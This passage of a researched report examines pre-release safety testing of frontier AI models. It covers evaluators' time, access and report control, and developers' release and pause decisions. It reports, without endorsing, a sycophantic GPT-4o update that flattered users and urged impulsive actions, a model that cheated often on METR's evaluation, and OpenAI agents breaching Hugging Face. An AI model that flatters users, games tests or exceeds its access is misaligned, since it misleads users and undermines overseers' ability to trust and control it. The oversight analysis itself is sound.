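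On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*. The next day Narayan, the British minister, announced that UK AISI would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models.

If a developer has a launch date, the order of the tests can decide whether the second one happens before release. If American agencies take 30 days and Tamarack launches Wren on day 31, the British testers get the model at the same time as customers, and any flaw they find will already be in the released version. Losing the British test before release could matter even if CAISI is just as good at finding flaws. If each institute independently caught 60% of serious flaws, the two together would catch 84%. The real gain would be smaller, since the institutes share methods and probably miss some of the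 same flaws.

Having the institutes test Wren one after the other has an advantage if there is enough time. The second institute would see Wren after Tamarack had responded to the first, and could use prompts Tamarack had never seen to test whether the changes had really fixed the flaws. In 2025, by contrast, both institutes worked alongside the developers through repeated changes, which helped them find complicated flaws but left no fresh reviewer for the final version.

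A developer would have to agree to the extra weeks, and under the present arrangements two governments would also have to allow them. When Bloomberg asked how long the British access would last, Narayan expressed confidence about the latest generation of models. But he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

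## Cases of company and outside reviewers facing a release date

Many pre-release reviewers of an AI model work for its developer. Others come from outside and need the developer's permission to see the model. Neither group can block a release, so their advice affects the release only if the developer chooses to act on it.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, although some of its own testers had doubts. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of how the update came to be released.

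The automated test results were generally good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which tracked the reactions of a small number of real users who were given the new version, and they seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the checks before release specifically measured sycophancy. Experienced staff also talked to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

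OpenAI considered holding back the update because of these impressions but decided that users' positive reactions mattered more. It later called this the wrong decision.

The favourable numbers were weaker evidence than they looked. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests count the same kind of rating. A model trained to please users will probably please them in a test too. Suppose, using invented figures, that one update in ten is badly sycophantic, and that users like 95% of the sycophantic updates and 80% of the sound ones. A good A/B result raises the chance that an update is sycophantic from 10% to 12%. If testers feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 10% of sound ones, their unease raises it further, to 44%. In this example, the testers' vague unease should therefore count for far more than the A/B result.

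By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users may have followed bad advice from the model before the rollback was complete.

OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to block launches over faults such as deception and unreliability, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first. The testers' advice now carries more weight, but OpenAI still decides whether to follow it. The company's account mentions no deadline or rival, so the case is better evidence of developers trusting favourable numbers too much than of developers rushing.

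### The time outside testers get

Outside experts might have spotted the fault, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. They would have needed time with the model, and outside testers often get little. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects testing periods that developers and evaluators had disclosed. An AI model did the research, and miclchen checked only part of it. The table shows entries from 2025 and 2026, plus a later one from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. SecureBio is a biosecurity nonprofit.

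| Model and launch date | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
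| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 working days |

These periods are short, but they do not show a steady decline. METR had only six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024. Developers do not disclose the length of many tests, so the typical period could be longer or shorter. Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most serious risks, and none of the tests in the table lasted that long.

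Suppose a team has a one-in-ten chance of finding a particular serious flaw on each working day. Its chance of finding the flaw is 27% in three days, 65% in ten and 88% in twenty. Some tests also take time to build. Apollo Research, another evaluator, received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It expected to need a significant amount of time to develop its experiments, and gave no formal assessment.

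The time left for repairs matters as much. METR got its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. Six days are enough to block a particular prompt or fix a simple software fault, but not enough for Tamarack's three-week retraining. An evaluator that reported a flaw like Wren's at that stage would in effect have been asking OpenAI to delay the release.

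### Who controls the findings

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose launch the US government had asked OpenAI to limit. METR tried to estimate the length of the longest tasks the model could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered none of its estimates robust. It still concluded, partly from other test scores OpenAI had shared, that the model did not reach OpenAI's "critical" threshold for AI that improves itself.

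OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's text. METR said both sides understood this as a check for confidential information, and that it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR had accepted the same approval requirement for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR worked unpaid and wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR signed off.

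The investigation of the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents provides better evidence of the effect of dependence. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. According to a Reuters report carried in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the two groups changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after OpenAI commented on it. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

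Rating agencies feared losing a fee. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which makes it less exposed to that pressure. But it can't examine an unreleased model without an invitation.

That September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction. SecureBio,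 which is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, has much less access and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI's terms, announced on 16 November, are more restrictive. Its four assessors are METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or commercial reasons and choose which employees Apollo's team may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the work as useful but thought it fell well short of the September promise. Intellectual property is an obstacle because the same evaluators may work for a rival, but evaluators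 may need the details a company most wants to protect.

| Reviewer | What it can see | Who controls the report? | Can it block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, testing GPT-5.6 Sol | The finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning | OpenAI had to approve it | No |
| Apollo, inside OpenAI for four months | Selected models, training data and test results | Apollo, subject to redactions | No |
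| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic has to approve it | No |
| METR, inside Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff can see | METR, subject to narrow redactions | No |
| FDA, reviewing a drug | The company's application, which must account for every study it sponsored | The FDA | Yes |

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. METR is well placed at Anthropic to find and publish problems, but the company invited it and can decline to do so again.

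Better access also does not guarantee a review before launch. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. On 12 March, METR published its review of Anthropic's report on the risk that the model would sabotage people's work. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, evidence that did not exist before the release.

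### Safety rules that depend on rivals

A developer can also write its response to competition into its own safety policy. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

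OpenAI's reason is that its own safeguards prevent less harm once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. That is true, but the effect is easy to overestimate. Suppose a rival's model blocks 50% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's blocks 95%. If the two fail independently, someone who tries both gets an answer to 52.5% of those requests. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards to block 60%, still more than the rival, that person would get an answer to 70%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out such a change, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met, and it wants to launch.

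Anthropic went further in February 2026, when a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot show that the risk is acceptable. Since 2023, the policy had committed the company to hold back models that were too dangerous for its existing safeguards. Anthropic cited competitive pressure and the lack of federal regulation, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026). A serious argument for this position is that if a careful company stops and others continue, the most capable models will come from less careful developers.

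However, a commitment to pause matters most when rivals are close behind. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, listed the change among several actions that he thought contradicted the company's cautious image, along with heavy spending to speed up AI research. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, Amodei replied with his own list of the company's costly choices, including delaying its Mythos model and strictly filtering biology questions.

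Anthropic had revised a promise before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safety measures before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without the detailed warning-sign tests the original promise called for at the next level, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. A young company has good reasons to correct an untested policy, but it can also change a voluntary rule just when the rule would become burdensome, and an outside reviewer can't hold the company to the old version.

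### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced two delays, which some reports treated as one. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. Separately, it postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. The training delay is six weeks, and Amodei said no specific incident had prompted it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

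The paused releases are closer to Tamarack's situation. Anthropic found its safeguards inadequate and delayed the product instead of launching with a quick fix. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as calling such delays "costly". He also said that Anthropic had limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. The news reports do not name the models or give the classifiers' failure rates. They also do not say whether an outside evaluator had recommended the pause, so it is unclear whether anyone's advice was decisive.

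The training delay gives Anthropic time to work on problems that a classifier cannot fix. The company has moved dozens of people to security, alignment and monitoring, and plans to move well over 100, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

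Anthropic could afford to delay for several reasons. It had just raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record. It had also updated its best models in recent months, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, so it still had strong products to sell. Postponing training does not reduce sales immediately, because the finished model would have been months away. Investors do not seem to have minded, since the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although other news may have contributed.

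Money isn't the only thing that determines when companies release models. In the summer of 2022, when Anthropic had about 50 employees, it held back its first Claude chatbot for more safety testing. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and Anthropic's delay probably cost it billions of dollars, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. In February 2025, safety staff warned Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Although he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and rivals were preparing launches, he delayed the release for almost a week of tests, which found the model less dangerous than feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg. OpenAI also followed its researchers' advice in September 2026, when it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after they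 raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

In both earlier Anthropic cases, the advice or worry came from inside the company and reached a chief executive who was inclined to listen. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that careful companies can start a "race to the top", because good safety practices attract staff and customers, and rivals then copy the practices. He concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. If the approach works, delay brings some commercial benefit, so a real repair would cost less than in the Tamarack calculation.

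A long delay probably would not survive a rival's release. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up half its lead, and a second one would use up the rest. He has promised to extend the training delay if safety progress is unsatisfactory in January. A strong new model from OpenAI or Google around that time would make that promise harder to keep, and since February Anthropic's policy has no longer committed it to stop on its own. Amodei does not want the public to rely on such restraint, and he has proposed binding rules that would also cover his rivals.

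### Advice that stays inside the company

Outsiders learned about the GPT-4o testers' doubts only because the update failed in public. OpenAI would have had no reason to mention those doubts if users had found the new version only a little too friendly. Former employees are another source of information about reviews. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had fired, said that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors bargain with the company for small improvements in access.

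Developers also choose what goes into their own reports. Anthropic's reports can run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admitted in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

This selection makes companies seem to overrule their testers less often, and with worse results, than they do. Suppose a company's testers object to 40 launches, the company overrules them 20 times, and two of those 20 launches go visibly wrong. Outsiders hear only about those two, where the testers were right, and may conclude that companies rarely overrule their testers and are always wrong when they do. This company overruled its testers half the time, and 18 of the 20 launches caused no visible harm. Some of the 18 objections may have been mistaken, and in other cases the company may have been lucky.

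Counting the objections before anyone knows how the launches turn out would avoid this problem. The embedded evaluators could do this if they saw internal warnings and could publish the totals, but thezvi noted that none of OpenAI's first four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their first assessment with an eight-week one in early 2027, in which Transluce would learn how test results influence release decisions. The terms of the first assessment bar Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which would exclude any model OpenAI decided not to release.
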